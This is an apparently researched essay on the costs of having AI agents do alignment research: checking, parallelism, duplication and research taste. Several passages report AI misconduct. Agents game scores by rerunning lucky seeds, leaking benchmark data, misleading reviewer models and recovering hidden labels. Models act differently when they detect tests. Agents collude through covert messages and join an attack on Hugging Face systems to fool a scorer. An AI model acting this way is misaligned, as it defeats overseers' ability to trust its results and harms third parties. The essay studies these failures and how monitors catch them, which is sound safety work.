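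The $1,000 for this result and Kanke's $22 per experiment are more consistent than they look. Both studies found agents competent at running experiments. The human authors also recognised the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own early ideas, which fits Kanke's finding that 44% of the proposals were obvious follow-ups. The agents had difficulty later, when their first ideas failed and they had to find better ones, a stage that a single round of five experiments doesn't reach.

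The two rejections are limited evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. The original authors had also spent months on their work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement. They released the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation, but withheld material that would reveal the paper that is still unpublished.

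Newer models may do better, but some evidence suggests that the problem persists outside benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### What a failed project adds to the cost of a finding

The cost of a finding includes the cost of the projects that failed. Suppose an open-ended project uses $1,200 of inference, and an expert then spends two days on the result at a cost of $2,400. If one project in five yields a finding, each finding costs an average of $18,000, including $14,400 for the four failures. A team that published only the successful project could truthfully report a cost of $3,600.

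Failures are more expensive in an open-ended project than in the deception or jailbreak experiments, because the expert has to read the failed papers as carefully as the good one. In those experiments, a failed attempt cost about $10 and the evaluator detected it automatically. A reliable AI reviewer that rejected the four failures at negligible cost would reduce the price in the example from $18,000 to $8,400. The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues contained many of the experts' criticisms, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether that reviewer would have accepted a good one. The Stanford reviewer, which the agents also consulted, favoured accepting early drafts.

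An experiment whose prediction fails can still produce a finding at the usual cost. Half of Kanke's sound experiments that missed their threshold still produced informative evidence, usually because it counted against the hypothesis. Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also ended with negative results, but their tests were too weak to support them. One of the human graders called the step from a few failed signals to a general conclusion "a huge leap". A negative result saves other researchers money only if they trust it enough not to repeat the work.

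Successful projects also use a lot of compute on ideas that add little. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let one agent work for ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition model. It tested about a hundred ideas and used about 2,400 hours of processor time, but one early idea produced about 80% of the improvement on one standard benchmark. Stopping early would have saved most of the compute, but the team had no way to know at the time that the later ideas would add so little.

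When every attempt fails, the total spending implies a minimum cost per finding but no maximum. If *N* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence, so each finding costs at least about a third of the total spending. For ResearchArena's 117 papers, the minimum is about $330 per paper of conference quality, or more if the attempts tended to fail for the same reasons.

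Two projects are too few to conclude much from this rule. Agents that succeeded half the time would fail both projects in a quarter of such studies. The rejections therefore don't show that open-ended alignment research by agents is unaffordable, and a team budgeting for it would have to guess the success rate.

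## The cost of checking what agents report

An expert takes about as long to check a result that cost $10 as one that cost $10,000. In the ten August runs, the agents of Chen and colleagues produced 1,601 methods for an estimated $16,000 at most. Having an expert spend an hour checking each method, at $150 an hour, would cost about $240,000, fifteen times as much as the research. Cheaper models would widen this gap, because they lower the price of each attempt and encourage teams to make more attempts.

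Teams run low-compute checks on every attempt and save the compute-intensive ones for a few promising results. How well this works depends on which faults each check can catch.

### Scores, monitors, replication and experts

Automatic scoring is the cheapest check. Half an hour of it costs $2 at the processor price assumed earlier, and it filters out methods that have no effect or damage the model. But it can't show whether the test measures the right thing. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

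Another weakness of alignment tests is that the model may detect them. In November 2026, METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will score well but may misbehave in use.

AI monitors look at how an agent got its score. In the August experiment, one monitor checked each method's code for rule violations before training began. Another compared the code with the agent's short paper, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out anything a reader would need to repeat the run. If the agent then changed the code, it needed new approval. The system froze the paper before any score came back, so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasoning to fit the result. After each run, another monitor searched the agents'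 full working records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every record that monitor flagged.

If monitoring the agents used as much inference as running them, it would cost about $6 per method. It probably costs less, because an agent rereads its own record many times while it works and a monitor can read it once.

Monitors are good at finding broken rules because the rules are written down. They are less useful for finding honest mistakes, especially ones the monitoring model would also make. Monitors also need testing. METR's *Updates* list two such tests in 2026. In one, two people spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and in the other, one person spent three weeks on parts of Anthropic's. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, the labor would have cost $36,000 for the first test and $18,000 for the second.

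Repeating an experiment can show whether its result was luck. Training and scoring one of the August methods again with a new random seed would take about an hour of processor time, or $4. Testing a method on new data or a new model costs more, but it exposes methods that depend on quirks of the original set-up. In April, Wen and colleagues used this kind of test to discover that one of their agents' best methods failed on coding.

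Rebuilding a result from its written description is the most expensive kind of replication. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives prices for PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An agent running on OpenAI's o1 model used about $400 of inference per paper. An AI judge then graded the attempt against about 400 criteria, which cost $66 with a small model as the judge and about $830 with o1. With the better judge, grading cost about twice as much as the attempt. Both models are old and the same work would be much cheaper now, but falling token prices reduce both costs and leave their ratio unchanged.

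Repeating whole evaluations is expensive too. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, and Hugging Face estimates that doing each run eight times would cost $320,000. Repeats are useful because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a single run may succeed in all eight runs of the same task only 25% of the time.

A small, well-chosen set of questions can cut the compute needed for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks 100-fold or more while hardly changing the ranking of models. The saving is at most about 3.5-fold for agent benchmarks, and there is no general shortcut for benchmarks that involve training a model, as most of the alignment experiments do.

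Expert review can catch what the other checks miss, such as a weak test, an overstated conclusion or a question that wasn't worth asking. Experts found each of these problems in at least one of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | Methods that have no effect or do damage | High scores reached for the wrong reason | $2 per method |
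| AI monitor | Broken rules, code that differs from its description | Honest mistakes, well-hidden cheating | Up to $6 per method |
| Rerun with a new seed | Lucky scores | Flaws in the test itself | $4 per rerun |
| Rebuilding from the description | Missing details, dependence on one set-up | Flaws in the original design | $500 to $1,200 per paper (older models) |
| Expert review | Weak tests, overstated conclusions | Mistakes that experts also make | $150 an hour |

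Suppose a team applied most of these checks to all ten August runs. Monitoring every method would cost up to $9,600. Rerunning each run's top three methods three times would add $360, and a day of expert review for each of the ten winners would add $12,000. The total of about $22,000 is far below $240,000, but more than the research itself cost.

### How often agents cheat

The monitors in the August experiment caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same training, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that resembled the benchmark too closely, and in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

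At a rate of 2.4%, about four of the roughly 160 attempts in each run are cheats. A team keeps only the best attempt, so a cheat that raised the score by a lot could have been the one it kept. The 39 cheats are only those the monitors found. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent that tried harder to raise its score could tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick its runs.

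In the April experiment, agents found patterns in the data that gave away correct answers, kept lucky runs, and used the scoring service to recover some of the hidden labels. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was as tight as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated.

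The cheating rate also depends on the task. The April agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the podcast host Robert Wiblin cites a METR finding that this model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. The 2.4% comes from a newer model working on problems where honest methods also raised the score, with a monitor reading its code in advance. A team with a harder problem or weaker monitoring should expect a higher rate.

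### Cheating among agents that share results

In both Anthropic experiments, agents read each other's results and built on each other's code. An undetected cheat with a high score could spread because other agents might mistake it for a good method. A search for cheating after the run can remove the result from the list, but other agents may have copied it by then. It is better to catch a cheat before the agent posts it, and probably also safer to keep blocked attempts off the forum, where other agents could learn from them.

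Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in only 2.4% of attempts, even though they shared their results. This may be because most of the cheats were reruns, which would look like ordinary results to anyone reading the forum.

If cheating spreads, it also becomes harder to estimate from a sample. Suppose one team in ten cheats in a quarter of its attempts and the others never cheat. The overall rate is 2.5%, about the same as in the August experiment, but a reviewer who read every attempt by one randomly chosen team would find no cheating nine times out of ten. Reading a few attempts from every team would take the same effort or less and be much more likely to reveal the problem.

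METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents cheated together on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and worked together to find a general way to fool the scorer. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

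The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, but they estimate that 30–40% of its target programs have the problem. Confirming that a task can be completed without cheating is part of a research team's preparation, and it may lower the cost of checking later.

### What $400,000 of checking bought

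METR has published one of the few available prices for a close study of what agents did. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in free API credits for calls to a company's models. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

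That is about $300 per transcript, about fifty times the $6 estimated above for monitoring one of the August methods. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators wanted to know how and why the agents had cooperated, which is harder to establish than whether one of them broke a rule. The investigators also had little reason to economise because the credits were free.

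If the three investigators worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, their time on site would have cost $21,600, about 5% of the total. So when a record is too long for people to read, the largest cost of checking it can be inference rather than human time.

The analysis this money bought was not very reliable. The investigators' AI agents wrote over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and to check against the transcripts. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of these errors, but also that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

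The agents doing the analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR's investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A research team that uses the same model to do the work and to monitor it runs a similar risk.

Even at this price, the investigation covered only part of what METR thinks an inquiry should include. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish both what happened and why, for example by tracing the behaviour to a particular part of a model's training. The six-day investigation did not examine how the models' training had contributed.

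### Errors that pass review without sabotage

Mathematical results can take much less work to check. If someone writes a proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, the program tests every step using almost no compute, and an expert only has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended.

An alignment result can be correct in every step and still support the wrong conclusion about a model's safety. This is the main concern of Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that it can happen even if no agent cheats. Developers may decide whether to release a model based on a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a given use. Building a safety case involves tasks that are hard to supervise. Reviewers have their own blind spots on these tasks, so some of the agents' errors will pass review.

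The errors can then add up when someone combines the results. Suppose agents run ten different tests for a dangerous tendency, and each test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises all ten tests and behaves well throughout. The true chance of missing the tendency is then at least 5%, and a safety case that assumed independence would understate it by a factor of about 500,000. This could happen even if every agent reported its test accurately and every reviewer found the report sound. Running another hundred tests with the same weakness would cost more and make the safety case look stronger, but the true risk would stay at about 5%.

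Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook the same flaws. The problem is probably worse with agents, because many copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake and a team can run many more tests that depend on it.

More encouragingly, Wen and colleagues found their agents' solutions much quicker to check than to devise. The solutions were short programs built from familiar parts, such as a model's confidence in its answers or its consistency when the order of two options is reversed. A person could follow the idea and then test whether it worked by scoring it on new data.

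Their reply holds for whether a method raises a score, but not for whether it would help people supervise a model much more capable than themselves, which no score in the experiment measured. Wen and colleagues also expect checking to get harder. They write that if developers train agents only to get good outcomes, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

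Checking a method can take much less time than devising it and still make up most of the total cost. Suppose a researcher would need 40 hours to devise a method but only four to check an agent's version. At $150 an hour, devising it would cost $6,000 and checking it would cost $600. If the agent produced the method for $10, as in the August runs, checking it costs 60 times as much as producing it.

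## What running many agents in parallel buys

At $10 per attempt, a team can afford to run hundreds of attempts at once. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of their agents in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. This would save time but not money, because ten agents working for one hour cost the same as one agent working for ten. The cost per finding stays the same only if ten times as many agents produce ten times as many findings, which they usually don't on a single problem. The best result improves slowly as attempts are added, part of its lead over the others is luck, agents repeat one another's ideas, and some steps can't start until others have finished.

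### The best of many attempts

A developer that wants to train deception out of a model needs one good method, so the quality of the best attempt matters more than the number of passable ones. Suppose that the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected quality of the best of *n* independent attempts, in standard deviations above the average, is

*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

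Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that an attempt falls below *x*. Their product in the formula describes one attempt landing at *x* while all the others land below it. The factor *n* is there because any of the *n* attempts could be the best.

Cook (2026) tabulates the expected distance between the best and worst of *n* draws in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. This is twice the expected distance from the mean to the best draw, so halving Cook's values gives 1.54 standard deviations for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 attempts, the formula gives 3.24. At $10 per attempt, the first $100 therefore buys 1.54 standard deviations, the next $900 buys 0.97 and the next $9,000 buys 0.73. One further standard deviation costs about $930 in the second step and about $12,300 in the third.

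The compute required rises because very good attempts are rare. About one attempt in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, one in 741 is at least three above, and one in 31,600 is at least four above.

Chance alone could explain why the August runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search. If 160 independent attempts brought no improvement on average, the expected best of the first 40 would be 81% of the expected best of all 160. Real attempts build on earlier ones, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a curve that flattens early is only weak evidence that the agents ran out of ideas.

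Assuming that quality is normally distributed can also understate the value of large searches. If the chance of exceeding a given quality instead fell as the inverse square of that quality, ten times as many attempts would make the best one about 3.2 times as good. The practical value of a discovery might follow this pattern, but a score with a maximum, such as safety headroom closed, can't do so for long. A team that can use every attempt above a fixed standard, such as one collecting test cases, gets ten times as many usable results from ten times the attempts, provided the results are all different.

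### Luck in the winning score

These figures assume that the team can tell which attempt is best. In practice it sees only a noisy score, so part of the winner's lead is luck.

If noise and true quality have equal variance, the standard deviation of scores is √2, or about 1.41, times that of true quality. The best of 100 attempts then scores 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 standard deviations of true quality above the average. But only half the variance in scores comes from real differences, so the top-scoring attempt's true quality is on average only half as far above the average, or about 1.77 standard deviations.

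| Attempts | Cost at $10 each | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | $1,000 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Rerunning the top-scoring attempts is a much cheaper way to improve the choice of method than making more attempts. Training and scoring one of the August methods again would cost about $4. If the team reran the ten highest-scoring of its 100 attempts three times each and chose by average score, it would spend another $120, and the expected true quality of its choice would rise from 1.77 to about 2.2. That is nearly as good as making 1,000 attempts without reruns, and the total cost would be $1,120 instead of $10,000.

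Noise was probably a smaller problem than this across a whole August run. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, before counting the randomness of training. Methods in the same run differed by much more than that. Near the top of a leaderboard, though, where many entries are variants of one method, a lead of a few points could be mostly luck. This may partly explain why a mid-ranked deception method did as well as the winner in simulated conversations.

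Agents don't yet guard against luck as well as good researchers do. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the most extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the luckiest one to train the next generation, and then repeated the process.

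Rewarding whatever raises the score can also narrow the search. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) calls this algorithmic mode collapse, in which agents rely on a shrinking set of changes that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved.

### Agents that have the same ideas

Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, and different models can too. In Kanke's study, agents based on four different models all ran the same check first on one paper.

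Similar attempts are less useful than independent ones. If half the variation in quality comes from the general approach and half from the details, the expected best of 100 attempts that all use one randomly chosen approach is no better than that of 16 attempts that each use a different approach. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that parallel projects need not be wasteful, since any of them may fail, but that projects with highly correlated risks tend to duplicate one another's successes.

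*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how much research proposals overlapped when agents generated them in groups. As the group grew from three agents to seven, the effective number of different ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, even though more ideas were possible on the same topics. A survey, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), suggests that this overlap may be built into current models, in which case adding agents won't reduce it.

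The April experiment is the best evidence that people can keep parallel agents from converging on the same few kinds of methods. Wen and colleagues compared a team whose agents each had a starting direction with a team whose agents had none. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods. The agents without directions soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions stayed spread out, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

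More detailed guidance did not help. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was itself skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work. Agents that had committed to an idea kept wasting compute on it after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction.

In August, Chen and colleagues got a different result when they tried to diversify their teams with human ideas. They gave teams of five agents working on jailbreaks either no human idea, one idea shared by the whole team, or a different idea for each agent, and ran each setup seven times. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits when all methods belong to the same family and 3 bits when eight families are equally common.

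Teams with five different ideas started with 1.9 bits of diversity, equivalent to using 3.7 families of methods equally, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for teams with a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half of the search, both kinds of team and the teams without human ideas were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. The extra diversity did not improve the results. The teams without human ideas finished highest, although the differences were within the margin of error.

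### Why the two studies disagree about diversity

The August result shows that different starting points are not enough to maintain diversity. The teams lost it too early for the result to show that diversity is useless. Each agent had to implement the human idea it started with, but could then read the leaderboard and move to whatever was winning. The April directions were vaguer, so an agent could try many methods without leaving its own direction, which may be why the team stayed diverse for longer.

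The problems also differed in how much was already known about them. Weak-to-strong supervision had no established solution, and most of the earlier methods that Wen and colleagues tuned reached only about 0.2. The August failures had been studied extensively. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed a 2023 paper in training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents lose little by converging on an approach that earlier research has shown to work, so exploring many approaches should be more useful when nobody knows which methods are good.

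The difference may also be partly due to chance. The April comparison had only one team of each kind, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating a run could change its result considerably. Their comparison, with 21 runs, is stronger evidence, but it covers only one failure and one target model.

Chen and colleagues also reran the searches on sycophancy and power seeking with an AI judge that blocked any method it rated as not surprising enough. The new winning methods matched or beat the original ones on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the original, but the new sycophancy method was worse than the original and barely better than no training.

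Giving each agent its own direction still seems sensible on an open problem. If a researcher takes an hour to write nine short directions, that costs $150, less than 1% of the April agents' $18,000 bill. There is less reason to expect a benefit on a well-studied problem.

### Sharing results

Hiding agents' results from one another keeps them from copying, but it can also make them less effective. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a sycophancy run, the safety headroom closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without a forum, agents can't build on one another's good methods or learn from one another's failures.

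The six-point drop is weak evidence, since each figure comes from a single run. In the same tests, a team with no internet access but with a prepared literature review reached 29.4%, six points above the unrestricted team. Losing the internet is unlikely to have helped that much, so chance can probably produce a gap of this size. Chen and colleagues note that the results of repeated runs differed by more than the gaps between these conditions.

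Sharing findings also helped in the April development runs. Wen and colleagues tried storing findings in a database that agents could search by keyword, giving agents a remote search tool, and copying every finding into each agent's workspace. Copying worked best because agents could browse and find results they would not have thought to search for. It may be better to share everything but give agents different directions, as the more successful April team did.

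### The duplication exponent

Economists have a standard way to describe duplicated research. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), research output rises less than in proportion to the number of researchers. In its simplest form, the relationship is

new ideas per year = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^φ

*R* is research effort, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The duplication exponent, λ, is 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work and lower if they do. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort produces only 3.2 times as many ideas, so each idea takes 3.2 times as much effort.

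Jones and Williams (*Too Much of a Good Thing?*, 1999) call duplicated research the "stepping on toes" effect. Two laboratories may unknowingly make the same discovery, or companies may race one another for a patent. In their model, λ, the exponent on research effort, equals the return on research spending times that spending's share of output, divided by productivity growth. Cautious values of 30%, 2.2% and 1.25% give a λ of about 0.5, which they consider a plausible lower bound. They also mention an earlier estimate of about 0.2 but doubt it, partly because it relies on patent counts. At 0.2, ten times the effort would produce only 1.6 times as many ideas.

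These estimates are a loose guide to research agents. Rival companies hide their work from one another, while agents on a team can share everything, which should reduce accidental repetition. But copies of one model have more similar ideas than people at different companies do. When a group grew from three agents to seven, the number of different ideas rose from 3.1 to 3.3, which implies an exponent below 0.1, although this measures how varied the ideas were, not how many were useful. Running the same task with different numbers of agents would be the direct way to estimate λ for alignment research, but neither Anthropic study reports doing this.

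### Steps that must follow one another

Even agents with completely different ideas can't do all their research at once, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster of processors only allows more experiments in each round. One therefore can't replace the other, even if both use the same number of processor-hours.

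The April agents worked for 800 hours in total, which 800 agents could in theory do in one hour. But training the student model once could take nearly two hours, so many agents wouldn't finish one experiment. In August, five agents tried about 150 methods in 48 hours, or one method per agent every 1.6 hours. With 150 agents, the same number of attempts would take under two hours and cost about the same, but every agent would have to choose its method before seeing any results.

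Some of the August progress depended on seeing earlier results. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents mainly used supervised fine-tuning at first. Around the middle of the run, they switched to preference optimization because it was scoring better. This method trains a model to favour one answer over another.

The two week-long runs on larger models give a rough idea of how much learning can add. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best method closed 20% of the safety gap after one day and 39% by the third. If the agents had submitted methods at a steady rate and learned nothing, the best-of-*n* formula predicts that the best score would have risen by about a quarter over that period, again assuming that methods bring no improvement on average. The score nearly doubled, so the agents were probably building on earlier results. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best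 score rose from 17% after the first day to 22% at the end of the week, about what chance would produce. With one run on each model, it's hard to say which result is typical.

Steps that can't overlap also limit how much time a team can save. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, including 20 hours for steps that must follow one another, such as a long training run and then a test of the result. Ten agents can share the other 80 hours of work and finish in 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast. A thousand agents would finish in just over 20 hours, almost five times as fast, and no number of agents could finish in less than 20. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

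Alignment research may have more of these steps in future. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. If each test takes three days, ten tests that each build on the last take a month, however many agents are available.

Most of these limits matter much less when agents work on different problems. The ten August runs could all have happened at the same time, and each produced a winning method for a different failure. At the prices assumed earlier, covering another failure would cost about $3,060, half of it for the benchmarks. A second run on a failure already covered would cost $1,560, but by the best-of-*n* formula, going from 160 attempts to 320 would raise the expected best by less than a tenth.

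## Choosing research questions when experiments are cheap

A researcher who can run only one experiment a month has to choose it carefully. A team that pays $10 per attempt can run hundreds, and may seem to have no need to choose. A simple rule is to run an experiment if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the experiment produces a finding, *V* is what the finding would be worth to the team, and *c* is the expected cost of running the experiment and checking its result. Cheap agents lower the running cost, which makes less likely ideas worth trying, but somebody still has to pay for the checking.

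### How unlikely an idea can be

The table shows the lowest chance of success at which an experiment is worth running, assuming a finding is worth $20,000 and an expert charges $300 to check a result. In the last two rows, the expert sees only results that pass an automatic test. The test passes 80% of real findings and 5% of false ones.

| Cost of running | Results the expert checks | Lowest chance worth running |
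|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | All | 26.5% |
| $10 | All | 1.55% |
| $0 | All | 1.5% |
| $10 | Those that pass the test | 0.16% |
| $0 | Those that pass the test | 0.10% |

When the running cost falls from $5,000 to $10, the team can afford to try ideas that work about one time in 65. Making the runs free barely changes this, because the expert still charges $300. The automatic test makes it worth trying ideas that work only one time in 630. Even then, checking false alarms costs an average of $15 per attempt, more than the $10 run.

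Testing unlikely ideas also makes a passing result less trustworthy. If one idea in four is right, 84% of the results that pass this test are real. If one in a hundred is right, only 14% are real, so the expert checks about seven results for each finding.

The rule assumes that the team can buy as many checks as it likes. If its only expert has time for 20 checks a week, testing about 350 ideas with a 1% chance of success will use up that time and yield roughly three findings. Ideas with a 2% chance would yield about five from the same 20 checks. So choosing ideas carefully still matters when experiments cost almost nothing, because it saves the expert's time.

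### Predicting results before running experiments

Selecting experiments also saves compute when a model can predict which ones will do well. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta (2026) had language models compare candidate solutions to machine-learning problems before a research agent ran them. With this guidance, the agent needed about 15 hours to match the results it otherwise achieved in 24. Its average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model choosing the candidates could also run small pilot experiments.

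*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports a similar test in which a model picked three of 16 proposed experiments and was scored on the gain lost when it missed the best one. Giving the model knowledge from the same research setting cut that loss by 58%. Knowledge from other settings cut it by 52%, so some of what a model learns about one problem is useful on another.

Better predictions save a team very little if it can run all 16 experiments for $160, but they are more useful for large models. Processors for each of the week-long August runs cost an estimated $48,400, and a saving as large as the one Foster and colleagues found would be worth about $18,000. However, both studies used tasks with automatic scores, which many alignment proposals lack.

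### How well models judge safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures models' research taste on proposals for empirical AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. For each pair, a model has to choose the proposal that the researcher preferred.

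Researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models did no better than chance, within the margin of error. That margin is about 10 points either way for each model, so even Fable 5's 60% is only narrowly better than chance.

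The 77% depends heavily on the discussion and on which judgments the benchmark kept. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall and 68% of the time on judgments made with strong confidence. The discussion therefore didn't increase overall agreement, though it seems to have made the researchers' confident judgments more reliable.

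The models didn't discuss the proposals, and they couldn't skip pairs they were unsure about. The study therefore shows that they did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, on pairs where a researcher felt sure, but not that a model is worse than one researcher working alone. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so more time might also have improved their judgments.

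Some of the models' errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than chance. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question improved accuracy on those pairs by 17 points on average.

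A more basic limitation is that nobody ran the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts rather than whether the experts were right. Kanke cites an earlier study in which experts rated ideas written by models as more novel than human ones, but this advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

Cheap experiments could settle some of the experts' disagreements. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of them to different expectations about results, such as whether a technique would generalize, and a small experiment can often test these. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently, which experiments can't resolve. Many of the rest had ordinary causes, such as a researcher misreading the proposal (17%).

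Whether to ask an expert depends on the size of the project. At $150 an hour, ten minutes of a researcher's time costs $25, which is more than one of the August attempts cost. But the human proposals that inspired the benchmark were for four-month projects with up to $15,000 a month for compute. Having two researchers compare two such proposals would cost $100, which is negligible if it keeps the team from spending up to $60,000 on the wrong one.

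### Agents that rank their own experiments

In Kanke's study of small experiments, each agent ranked its five proposals before any of them ran. The top-ranked proposal was the one AI auditors later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is not clear evidence that the agents could judge which experiments were worth running, because picking the proposal each agent had written first worked about as well. The top-ranked proposal did only 3 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

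Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order. The experiment written first was an obvious follow-up 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the one written last. First choices also passed the threshold the agent had set more often than last choices did (47% compared with 29%). A team that ran only the first choices would therefore see more successes, but it would probably learn fewer unexpected things.

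The agents were better at estimating the chance that an experiment would pass. Kanke scored these forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the planned experiments did about as well as the agent, so a team can get a second forecast with little compute. But the rule uses the chance of a finding, which is different from the chance of a pass because an experiment can pass its threshold without producing anything new or useful.

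These results might understate the agents' judgment. They knew that all five experiments would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them. In any case, a team has little reason to run only one of the five when each costs a few dollars.

Choosing the larger question may be harder. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested agents on a research topic that people had already studied. An author of the original paper on that topic rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. The study calls this a streetlight effect, a tendency to search where it is easy to look. The ratings are one person's opinion about one topic, but they fit Kanke's finding that agents often propose the obvious next step.

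### Diversity as a substitute for taste

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste at all. If taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, they argue, trying a diverse set of directions might replace it. Their example is estimating the probability that each label is correct, an elegant idea that may still work less well than simply training a model on its own predictions. In that case, a team that tried both would find the better method, even though a researcher choosing by elegance would have missed it.

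In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike similarly suggests that models could try many things that someone with better taste would reject, then filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones many times. Leike also writes that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. Their short duration is a weak reason to discount them, because a choice that takes an hour can determine how a team spends the next four months.

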